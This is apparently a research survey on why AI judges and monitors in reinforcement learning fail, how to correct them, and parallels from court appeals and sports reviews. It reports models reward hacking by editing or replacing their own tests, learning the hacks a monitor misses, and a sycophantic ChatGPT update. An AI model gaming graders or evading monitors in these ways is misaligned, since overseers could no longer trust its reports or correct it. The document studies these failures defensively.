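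*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. Over 1,000 sentence pairs, φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.95 votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.56.

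Three other tests gave similar results. SNLI uses the same kind of question as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, judges choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses. The last column gives the accuracy Kohli predicted for a panel of equally good judges with independent errors.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Independent panel |
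|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel on MNLI and better on the other tests, but a developer needs trusted labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

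All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 90.9% of those unanimous verdicts were right. The other 9.1% were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if the judges had erred independently. Agreement was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

Some of the shared error may come from ambiguous questions, where the most common human answer is debatable. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, but even on those the panel was worth just 2.67 votes. Using judges from different companies didn't help much either, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the average correlation rose to 0.456.

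### A shared blind spot

Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers, and an answer passes only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of wrong answers pass.

Now suppose that 4% of wrong answers fool all three judges, and that each judge independently accepts 6.25% of the remaining wrong answers. Each judge still accepts 10% of wrong answers overall, but 4.0% pass all three, forty times as many as before. The correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.38, close to Kohli's measurement. Adding six more judges fooled by the same answers would still let 4% through.

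A policy in training could worsen the problem by learning to produce answers that fool all three judges. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept an answer also rejects more correct answers than a single judge would. If each judge independently rejects 5% of correct answers, the panel rejects about 14%.

### Combining correlated votes

A better way of counting votes might recover part of what a panel loses when its judges' errors are correlated. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. The best stable result closed about 11% of the gap between the panel and one with independent judges.

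CARE, a method Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, directly models the correlations between judges. Kohli reports that it reduces aggregation error by up to 25%. Gupta and Joshi write that it beats majority voting on most benchmarks and resists two of the stock phrases that fool AI judges.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Kohli's percentages measure how much of the gap to an independent panel was closed, while CARE's measure how many errors were removed. Kohli's best result came on AlphaNLI, where accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%. That closes about a tenth of the gap to the 96.3% predicted for an independent panel and removes about 7% of the panel's errors. If CARE removed 25% of those errors, accuracy would reach 91.5%, roughly level with the best single judge but well short of 96.3%. The 25% is CARE's best result, and it comes from other data.

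Kohli did not run CARE but argues that it would face the same limit, because the strongest correlations are between models from different companies and don't follow an obvious pattern. CARE may well be the better method when judges share a bias it can detect, but it can't recover the right answer from votes alone if every judge makes the same mistake for no visible reason. Neither study used its combined verdicts to train a model.

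### Judges that share a rubric

A separate panel can also show what a model has learned from a single judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with one AI judge awarding credit item by item against a rubric. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded the answers without influencing training. A credit counted as undeserved only if all three rejected it, so the counts are conservative.

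When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. The share of undeserved credits rose to 65% in medicine, a rise that Gupta and Joshi cite, and reached 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Each combination of judge and subject had only one training run, but two larger models trained with GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge showed the same rise.

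The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave full credit for requirements that an answer only partly met, credited claims that the answer never stated, and accepted content that was merely on the right topic.

A better judge could not repair the rubrics. The panel of three models compared medical answers from before training with answers from after training under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including particular content, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A stronger judge would have upheld these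 scores on appeal, because it would have applied the same rubrics.

Regrading with three frontier models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the trained model's probabilities. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. The difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. When the model was trained with the weak judge, that judge's score did not reveal the peak, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

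### Judges that answer first

A developer can also try to make one judge harder to sway instead of adding more judges. In commit-first judging, the judge solves the problem before seeing the candidate answer and accepts the candidate only if the two match. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites an experiment in which a judge that reasoned with the candidate in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, while a judge that committed first accepted 1.2%. Gozel examined 24 relevant default settings in popular evaluation software and found that none uses commit-first judging.

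Gozel then tested the method on four small programming tasks. In each of twelve rounds, a model wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores served as examples for the next round. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests showed which programs were correct. On two of the tasks, the model wrote correct programs from the start, which left nothing to exploit. For the other two, the table shows how many of the 96 programs in each run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

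| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first judging, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping number ranges | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the first task, the faulty programs merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. Under ordinary conditions, the judge described the faulty line accurately but gave it as a reason for a perfect score. The problem went away when the judge first committed to its own solution, which was correct.

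In the second task, the judge's solution accepted badly formed durations. In one commit-first run, the final programs passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's solution, while their scores averaged 0.99.

The method therefore depends on the judge being able to do the task. In separate trials, Opus 4.8 solved the range task in one of three attempts and never solved the duration task. Its clean record on ranges may be partly luck, since the method relies on a single committed solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the range task in all three attempts. With Haiku as the judge, even under ordinary judging, only 4 of the run's 96 programs scored at least 0.8 despite failing the hidden tests, and the final programs passed all of those tests.

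Gozel recommends running such trials, which cost a few pence here, before relying on a judge. They require a trusted check like the hidden tests, which many harder tasks lack. The experiment only selected among programs and did not update the model that wrote them. In training, a wrong solution from the judge would have the same effect as a wrong answer key.

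## Tests of later review and correction

Appeals and panels help most before anyone acts on a verdict. A later review can still help by correcting a score before the training algorithm uses it, changing the scores that later attempts get, removing what a model learned from a bad score, or reversing a decision that relied on one.

| What the review does | After the model's update | After someone acts on the verdict |
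|---|---|---|
| Corrects a score before use | Too late for that score | Too late |
| Changes future scores | Still possible | Still possible |
| Removes what the model learned | Possible with a saved copy or advance preparation | Possible, but the action stands |
| Reverses the decision | Leaves the model unchanged | Depends on the action |

Correcting a score in time is hard because training uses scores almost immediately. A reviewer who finds a mistake 20 steps later can't subtract its effect, because the mistake changed the model and the changed model has written every attempt since. The surest remedy is to return to a copy of the model from before the mistake and repeat the training with the right score. Khalifa and colleagues did something similar. They removed the hacks from their training data and started again, which kept hacking near zero. But they knew which examples were hacks,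 and repeating a large training run is expensive.

Future scores are easier to change than what a model has already learned. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release audit had not indicated misalignment as severe as Anthropic later found. The company has since added tests for the behaviour and renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage it. A model already trained in such an environment keeps what it learned unless further training changes it.

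The kind of decision mostly determines whether anyone can reverse it. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic ChatGPT update, but it could not undo what users had already done on ChatGPT's advice. The experiments below concern scores and training, and none tests reversing a decision.

### How long a bad score can go unnoticed

Suppose a reviewer re-examines a random 1% of attempts and always recognises an undeserved reward. A mistake that occurs only once has a 99% chance of escaping review. A recurring mistake is easier to find, because each repetition gives the reviewer another 1% chance of seeing it. After n undeserved rewards, the chance that the reviewer has seen at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at n = 69 and 95% at n = 299.

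The number of updates this takes depends on how fast the mistake spreads. The table assumes 256 attempts per training step, as in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

| Undeserved rewards per step | Updates before a 50% chance of discovery | Updates before a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 69 | 299 |
| Always 3 | 23 | 100 |
| 1 at first, doubling every 10 steps | 26 | 45 |

In the last case, every attempt in the batch would use the trick by step 80. The reviewer would probably find it well before then, but 45 updates might already have used undeserved rewards, and about 9% of attempts would be using the trick. If the reviewer took another 20 steps to reach a verdict, that share would rise to 35%.

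Reviewing only accepted attempts would uncover undeserved rewards sooner. If the grader accepts a quarter of all attempts, the same number of reviews covers 4% of accepted attempts instead of 1%, and the chance of finding at least one undeserved reward passes 50% after 17 have occurred instead of 69. However, the reviewer would miss all wrongly rejected answers.

### Mixing in a trusted grader

A developer with an expensive but trusted grader could also use it for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this by replacing their faulty grader with the perfect one at regular intervals.

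For errors that had caused a plateau, using trusted verdicts at one training step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For an error that had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly, while one in two prevented it. Even one step in ten requires 12,800 trusted verdicts over a 500-step run.

In most cases, the models kept producing whatever triggered the faulty grader but learned to combine it with correct working. This explains why so few trusted steps could be enough. Once the faulty grader accepts every attempt, the model learns only from the trusted steps.

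The same reasoning may explain why a collapse is harder to stop. After training with the "python" error, Qwen was right only 0.6% of the time, so only about 2% of groups of four attempts would contain a right answer. A perfect grader would reject every attempt in the other groups, which also teaches the model nothing. The trusted steps therefore have to come often enough to keep the model's accuracy from falling that low.

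Because the habit persists, if a developer went back to using the faulty grader alone, the model would already be able to get high scores from it.

### Spending a limited number of trusted checks

The same number of checks might help more if developers choose which cases to check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested this on models that grade themselves. The model answers each mathematics problem several times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key. This works at first, but when the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model give it even more often. The error then becomes more likely to be used as the key again, and performance eventually collapses.

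Wang and colleagues allowed the training algorithm to buy the true answers to 20% of the problems. They measure the value of a true answer by how much it would change the advantages within a group:

gap = √(sum over attempts of (advantage under the true answer − advantage under the voted answer)²)

In a group of eight attempts, the gap is 0 if the voted answer is right. If five attempts share a wrong answer, the gap is 2.8 when none of the other three is right and 5.3 when two of them are. A true answer therefore makes the most difference when the majority is wrong but some attempts are right.

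The algorithm can't calculate the gap until it has the true answer, so Wang and colleagues built CARE, a method that predicts the gap. One small classifier estimates whether the voted answer is right, and another estimates the gap on the doubtful problems. CARE trains on the voted answers that look most reliable, gets true answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and discards the rest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

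| True answers used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% with the most varied attempts | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20% with the largest true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% chosen by CARE, doubtful problems discarded | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Supplying true answers to a random fifth of the problems made little difference, and simple ways of targeting problems did no better. Even choosing problems by the true gap helped only the two larger models, and this is impossible in practice because it requires knowing every answer in advance.

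CARE did better partly because it discards doubtful problems. When Wang and colleagues trained the other methods only on the true answers they had bought, without the voted ones, the results improved. Correcting a fifth of a set of unreliable answers does little good if the model still trains on the errors in the rest. Targeting also helped, since CARE's scores fell when it bought answers for randomly chosen doubtful problems.

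For some mathematics problems, a formal proof can replace a bought answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) again picks the model's most common answer, and software then tries to prove it correct in Lean, with one check for every eight attempts. If the proof succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer earn a reward. If it fails, the answer may still be right, because the software may have missed a proof. The method then gives that answer a small penalty and scores each other answer by how common it is among the remaining attempts.

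Chen and colleagues trained three models this way. Each model's average score across nine benchmarks was within 0.4 points of its score when trained on true answers, and 0.9 to 2.8 points above its score when trained on votes alone.

Another of their comparisons suggests caution about differences this small. One variant still rewarded the winning answer when the proof failed. As described, it rewards the winning answer every time, just as plain voting does, yet it averaged 34.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.4% for plain voting. Unless the two set-ups differed in some other way, chance can produce larger gaps than those between the main methods.

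The proof check also makes mistakes. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for an AI judge. It accepted 88.0% of the right answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the proof check's mistakes to the steps before the proof, such as translating the problem into Lean.

Both methods address the mistakes of a model that votes on its own answers. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error, so these results may not carry over to leaky tests or biased judges.

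### Discarding or penalising flagged attempts

When a monitor flags an attempt before the update, the developer can discard or penalise it. Either choice can favour hacks that the monitor misses. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains two hacks that each earn a reward of 1, and 14 honest failures that earn 0. The monitor catches one of the hacks.

| Treatment of the caught hack | Advantage of the caught hack | Advantage of the missed hack |
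|---|---|---|
| None | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Discard it | No update | +3.74 |
| Subtract 1 from its reward | −0.26 | +3.87 |
| Subtract 2 from its reward | −2.83 | +2.83 |

In all three cases where the developer acts on the flag, the missed hack gains more than it would have without a monitor. If nothing distinguishes the caught hack from the missed one, the updates partly cancel, and a penalty can make hacking less common overall. But if the monitor consistently overlooks one kind of hack, training can favour that kind, as Baum warned. A penalty has this effect most directly, because it pushes the model away from the caught version while rewarding the missed one.

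*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of defences against reward hacking, compares the two treatments on programming problems. The model, Qwen3-4B, could pass by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of responses. Without a defence, hacking became dominant within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained model hacked 79% of the time.

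Penalties prevented hacking more reliably than discarding did. With a perfect monitor, the model hacked about 0% of the time after training with penalties and 0.9% after training with discarding. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified only about half of the attempts correctly during training but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against hacking, but hacking took over in two of the three runs that discarded what it flagged. Across all the monitors, the hacking rate exceeded 20% in four runs with discarding and one with penalties.

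Discarding flagged samples can give each missed hack more influence on the update, because a monitor with many false alarms removes much of the batch. Discarding also does nothing to discourage related habits. Even with the perfect monitor, the model increasingly wrote its own test function alongside correct solutions, a habit the monitor didn't count as hacking.

Discarding did less damage to honest work. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding scored 2.3 points higher on the programming problems than those trained with penalties, probably because penalties triggered by false alarms also discouraged good code.

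Penalties failed when they were too small. In this benchmark, a penalty cancelled the reward for a correct solution, so hacks still earned an average reward of 0.1 when a monitor caught 90% of them. Honest work earns less than that on problems the model solves less than 10% of the time. In one of three runs with a 90% accurate monitor, hacking still took over.

The benchmark gives only weak evidence that models learned to avoid the monitor. In runs where hacking became dominant, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one run the responses became unusually long, and the AI judge was less accurate on long responses. The runs were too few to show that avoiding the monitor caused the decline.

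The effect is much clearer when the monitor has a fixed blind spot. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model in six simple environments where the monitor could detect only some forms of hacking. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned a small undeserved bonus for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flagged "actually" but not "indeed". When flagged answers were penalized, the model learned to write "indeed" every time. Across the six environments, both penalizing and discarding flagged outputs nearly eliminated the hacks that the monitor could detect but left high rates of those it could not.

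### Confining what flagged attempts teach

Ward and colleagues propose a third treatment, GRAFT, which lets the model learn from flagged attempts but stores what it learns where developers can delete it. GRAFT builds on gradient routing, a method that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024) to confine a capability to a chosen part of a neural network.

GRAFT works in four steps:

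1. The developers freeze the original model and add two small sets of new parameters to each layer, one to keep and one to delete later.
2. Attempts that the monitor does not flag update both sets. Flagged attempts update only the set to delete, with double strength so that the overall push on the model stays about the same.
3. Alongside this, the model practises with only the first set switched on, preferably on tasks where it can't cheat, so that it learns to work without the second.
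4. After training, the developers delete the second set.

The monitor never changes a reward. In the group of 16 above, GRAFT gives the caught hack and the missed hack the same advantage, about +2.8, so the model has no incentive to avoid detection.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and the number puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, in which the model can edit its own test. The monitor caught every attempt that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed other hacks, such as removing the rule that each number can be used only once. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test and learned to remove the rule in about 26% of attempts. The monitor would have flagged none of these, so a developer could have concluded that the model no longer hacked.

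With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both sets of parameters were active. After Ward and colleagues deleted the second set, the overall hacking rate fell to 1.6%, below the initial 4.7%. The model also solved 79.2% of puzzles honestly, up from 60.2%, though the paper elsewhere reports a gain of about 16 points. When flagged attempts updated both sets, deleting one of them still left hacking at about 22%, so the updates had to be kept separate.

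It is less clear why GRAFT also prevented hacks that the monitor missed, since those attempts update both sets. In the puzzle experiment, the likely reason is that the model already had an easy, detectable hack that earned full reward, so it had little to gain from finding another. But in some of the small environments, the model kept using undetectable hacks throughout training, and deletion still removed them. Ward and colleagues suggest that the second set may absorb what both kinds of hack have in common, but they call their evidence weak.

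If so, the monitor has to catch enough hacks for the second set to learn the general habit. In one small environment, Ward and colleagues swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks, and the model trained with GRAFT then hacked about 60% of the time. Lowering the monitor's chance of catching each detectable hack to 10% was often less harmful, perhaps because the hacks it caught were still varied.

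GRAFT also often left models worse at the intended task than a penalty did, possibly because the deleted set included some useful skills. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model hacked on every attempt, which left no honest work to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest work worth trying.

A further experiment used GRAFT to train Qwen3-32B to imitate recordings of other models' coding work. Half the recordings contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When told to hack, the GRAFT-trained model never did so on 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring an instruction isn't always desirable. Without the instruction, most methods led to little hacking, and the comparison was inconclusive. Each method had only one training run.

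The reinforcement learning experiments used simple rules as monitors in settings chosen because penalties failed there. They do not show how often penalties fail in ordinary training or how GRAFT would work with an AI judge.

GRAFT also has to be in place before training begins, and the monitor has to flag attempts as they occur. If a reviewer discovers an unflagged hack months later, developers can't move what the model learned from it into the set of parameters that is deleted. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a method that doesn't use labelled hacking attempts. It starts one set of parameters in a state that already favours hacking, so that this set attracts the relevant updates. The method suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

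### Judging with hindsight

A monitor can flag a rewritten test immediately, but bad advice may look good until someone follows it. For example, a shopper might give a thumbs-up to an AI adviser that confidently recommends a laptop, then find that the laptop lacks a feature they asked for.

*RLHS* (2025) presents a method in which raters see a simulated outcome of a model's advice before they judge it. The researchers tested it on three kinds of consulting task and in experiments with people. Models trained this way gave significantly more useful advice than models trained on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction remained high. The researchers also found signs that the benefits carried over from one task to another.

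Simulation lets the corrected score reach the training algorithm without waiting for real events, but it also becomes part of the grader, so raters won't see any harmful consequence it leaves out. The researchers expect simulation to be harder when consequences unfold over many stages, and suggest adapting it to the user and the situation. Using real outcomes would avoid the simulation's mistakes, but they might arrive weeks after the model's update. Developers could then use the better judgment to change future scores or return to a saved copy of the model, but they could not undo what the user had already done.

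## Evidence from courts and sport

Courts have heard appeals for centuries, and professional tennis has used automated review since 2006. Researchers have studied how well people choose which verdicts to contest, how the prospect of review changes the first judge's decisions, and when players try to win calls they don't deserve. Few experiments with AI have examined these questions.

### Letting the losing party choose

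*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues that correcting wrong verdicts through appeals can cost less than preventing them through better trials, because appeals use what losing parties know about the court's mistakes. If trial courts decide 100 of 1,000 cases wrongly and only the wronged parties appeal, the higher court rehears 100 cases instead of 1,000. A higher court that chose the cases itself would lack the losing parties' knowledge.

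The argument works only if an appeal is worth its cost to a wronged party and to nobody else. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) gives the condition as

Rc > c > Rn

Here c is the cost of an appeal, Rc is the expected return from appealing a wrong verdict, and Rn is the expected return from appealing a right one. Suppose overturning a verdict is worth $100,000, and appeals succeed 80% of the time against wrong verdicts and 10% of the time against right ones. Then Rc is $80,000 and Rn is $10,000. If an appeal costs $30,000, only wronged parties appeal. If it costs $5,000, every losing party appeals, but the court can deter those with weak cases by adding a $25,000 fee. If it costs $90,000, nobody appeals without a subsidy.

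Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* objects to how Shavell's model treats appeals courts. If only wronged parties appeal, a court could infer from the appeal that the verdict was wrong. But if courts overturned verdicts for that reason, every losing party would want to appeal. Shavell replies that appeals judges base their decisions on what happened at trial, and that law teachers thought it would be unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason to overturn a verdict. A developer could prevent the second grader from treating an appeal as evidence of error by not revealing which answers are under appeal.

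Shavell's condition also applies to a model that can give up some of its reward to have a rejected answer regraded. Suppose a passing answer earns 1, and the second grader accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Rc is then 0.9 and Rn is 0.05, so a fee of 0.3 makes an appeal worthwhile for right answers only. A model that is unsure of its answer would gain on average by appealing if the answer has more than about a 29% chance of being right. Its decision to appeal would therefore be some evidence that the answer is right, provided it can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Language models tend to be overconfident, but training could reduce this because failed appeals would lower the model's reward.

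A more serious problem is that training can raise Rn. If the model finds a kind of wrong answer that the second grader accepts 95% of the time, Rn rises to 0.95. That is above Rc, so no fee can separate deserved appeals from undeserved ones. Few litigants get enough practice before one court to learn which wrong arguments it accepts. A lawsuit also gives each side a reason to contest mistakes that favor the other, whereas a model appealing its own grades has no reason to contest one that is too high.

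### How baseball players use their challenges

Major League Baseball (MLB) introduced challenges to ball and strike calls in 2026. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls a strike if the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate, and a ball if it didn't. A third strike puts the batter out, and a fourth ball lets the batter go to first base. The batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call immediately, and a camera system makes the final ruling. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. A team with no challenges left at the start of an extra inning gets one.

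The limit on challenges isn't there to save money, since the cameras could call every pitch. *Inside Baseball* (2026) reports an MLB survey in which 47% of fans preferred challenges, 30% preferred human umpires alone and 23% preferred full automation.

Players made 10,557 challenges in the first regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the cameras overturned 54% of the challenged calls, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. For comparison, Lee, Han and colleagues found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) that umpires got about a fifth of calls wrong on pitches within three inches of the zone's edge. Players are therefore much better than chance at picking out wrong calls, which supports Shavell's premise that the people affected by a verdict know something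 useful about it.

Players also let many wrong calls stand. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and a challenge was available, batters challenged only about 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers about 31% to 65%.

Letting a wrong call stand can be sensible, because a failed challenge may leave the team unable to contest a more important call later. Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026), in *Challenge or Pass?*, calculate that a player should challenge if

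qG > (1 − q)L

where q is the probability that the call is wrong, G is the number of runs the team can expect to gain from correcting it, and L is the number it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer.

In one game, Starling Marte took a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. Overturning the call would have gained 0.782 runs, and a failed challenge would have lost 0.090 runs, so a challenge was worthwhile if Marte had at least a 10.3% chance of being right. He didn't challenge, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with nobody on base. That correction gained only 0.032 runs, so the challenge was worthwhile only if Lowe was at least 72.6% sure.

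The required confidence also depends on how many challenges remain. For a correction worth 0.10 runs at the start of a game, a home batter should be about 47% sure before challenging with two challenges left and 61% sure with one. Lee and colleagues found that, in practice, teams with one challenge left used it about as readily as teams with two, except when the call was very likely to be wrong.

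Pipping-Gamón and colleagues applied their rule to 983 games not used to develop it. The rule led to 6.14 challenges per game, of which 43.8% succeeded, while players made 4.59 challenges per game and won 54.7% of them. Yet the rule recovered more runs, 0.536 per game compared with the players' 0.452. The calculation relies on a model of how well players see pitches, and it ignores how a corrected call would have changed the rest of the game. Still, it shows why a success rate is a poor measure of an appeals system. A developer who rewarded an AI system for winning a high share of its appeals could teach it to leave important errors unchallenged when it is unsure about them.

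Players may be getting better at challenging calls. Teams challenged more often in the playoffs than in the regular season, and batters succeeded more often, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

### How review changes the first judge

Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of appeal improves first decisions, even when few appeals follow, because judges want to avoid reversals. But judges could also take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes.

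In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) examined both possibilities in men's professional tennis. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, was tracking where balls landed at some tournaments before players could use it to challenge calls. The researchers could therefore compare the accuracy of umpires' original calls, including those nobody challenged, in 109 matches without review and 589 with it. Under review, players had two or three challenges per set and kept those they won.

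The table shows what happened to every 100 calls on balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Balls that were out but called in | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Balls that were in but called out | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistaken first calls | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Mistakes corrected by a challenge | – | 3.5 |
| Mistakes left standing | 13.9 | 9.0 |

After adjusting for differences between matches, Almog and colleagues estimate that review lowered the rate of mistaken first calls by 1.1 percentage points, though this drop could be due to chance. They found no sign that umpires became less careful overall.

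The kind of mistake umpires made changed more clearly. The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it. Umpires had a reason to prefer mistaken "in" calls. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so after a reversal the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Reversing an "in" call usually settles the point.

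Tournaments didn't adopt review at random, and the shift shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review. But changes within matches point the same way. After a reversal, umpires' later close calls moved away from the kind of mistake the cameras had just exposed, and they moved further after a mistaken "out" call.

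A shift like this can make review less valuable than expected. A forecast that assumed umpires would not change their behaviour would overstate the benefit if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call.

Lee and colleagues found that baseball umpires called strikes on 25.6% of sinkers (a type of fastball) just outside the strike zone in 2026, compared with an average of 43.7% over the previous eleven seasons. Umpires wrongly called balls on sinkers just inside the zone about as often as before. MLB also changed the definition of the strike zone that year, so review may not be the only cause. After camera review overturned a call, umpires tended to adjust similar calls for the rest of that game, but the researchers could not detect the adjustment in the umpire's next game.

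Umpires' older bias against calling a third strike has persisted. Green and Daniels, in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, found it in a study of over a million pitches from 2009 to 2011. With two strikes against the batter, the probability of a called strike fell by as much as 19 percentage points in the corners of the zone. Lee and colleagues found that umpires still used a smaller zone in 2026 when the batter had two strikes and no balls. Umpires' errors are therefore partly systematic and concentrated on calls that can end a batter's turn.

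An AI judge doesn't change after a reversal unless developers retrain it or show it the result. If they retrained it only on successful appeals against rejections, every correction would teach it to accept more answers. It could then accept more wrong ones, much as tennis umpires became more willing to call balls in.

### When footballers dive

Some football players try to cause a wrong call by diving, which means falling on purpose and pretending that an opponent's tackle caused it, in the hope of winning a free kick. In *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, David, Condon and colleagues (2011) reviewed television footage of 60 matches from six professional leagues. One observer classified about 2,800 falls and judged 169 of them to be dives. Referees rewarded about a third of the dives and punished none.

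Players dived more when a free kick was worth more. They dived at least twice as often in the penalty area they were attacking as in any zone of their own half, and more often when the scores were level than when their team was ahead or behind. Scores may be level for more of a match, which could explain part of the second difference.

Players dived more near the goal, even though referees rewarded a smaller share of dives there. This fits the payoff condition for doubtful work if the larger prize makes up for the lower chance of success. An AI system might likewise target a grader's hardest cases if they carry the largest rewards, even if the grader is more careful with them.

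Dives were also more common in leagues whose referees rewarded a larger share of them, and the six leagues ranked in the same order on both measures. Lenient referees may encourage diving, but players in some leagues may also be more convincing, and six leagues are too few to separate these explanations.

Derbyshire, Angel and Bushell (2016), in *When Pain Brings Gain*, found a similar pattern in 183 matches. In the last 15 minutes, teams that benefited from stopping the game had significantly more minor injuries than teams that didn't, which suggests that some players were faking injuries.

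### What differs for a trained model

The people in these studies learn slowly and separately. The MLB data contain about 355,000 ball and strike calls that players could have challenged, spread over a whole season and many players. DeepSeek-R1's main training run graded about 15 times as many attempts, all made by one model. A player whom a referee rewards for a dive may dive again, and others may copy it, but when a grader rewards a trick, the update changes the model that writes every later attempt.

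The cameras that make the final call in tennis and baseball are also unusually hard to fool. A batter can't make them misplace the ball by changing his stance, but a model may learn to fool an AI judge that hears its appeals. Sport therefore gives better evidence about appeals to a reliable check, such as a sound set of hidden tests, than about appeals from one AI judge to another.

Footballers also have reasons not to dive besides the referee, such as their reputation with opponents and fans. A model's restraint comes from its earlier training, and further rewards can weaken it. Referees reward about a third of dives, yet players dive only about three times a match. On problems that a model can rarely solve honestly, a trick rewarded about a third of the time could become its usual answer.
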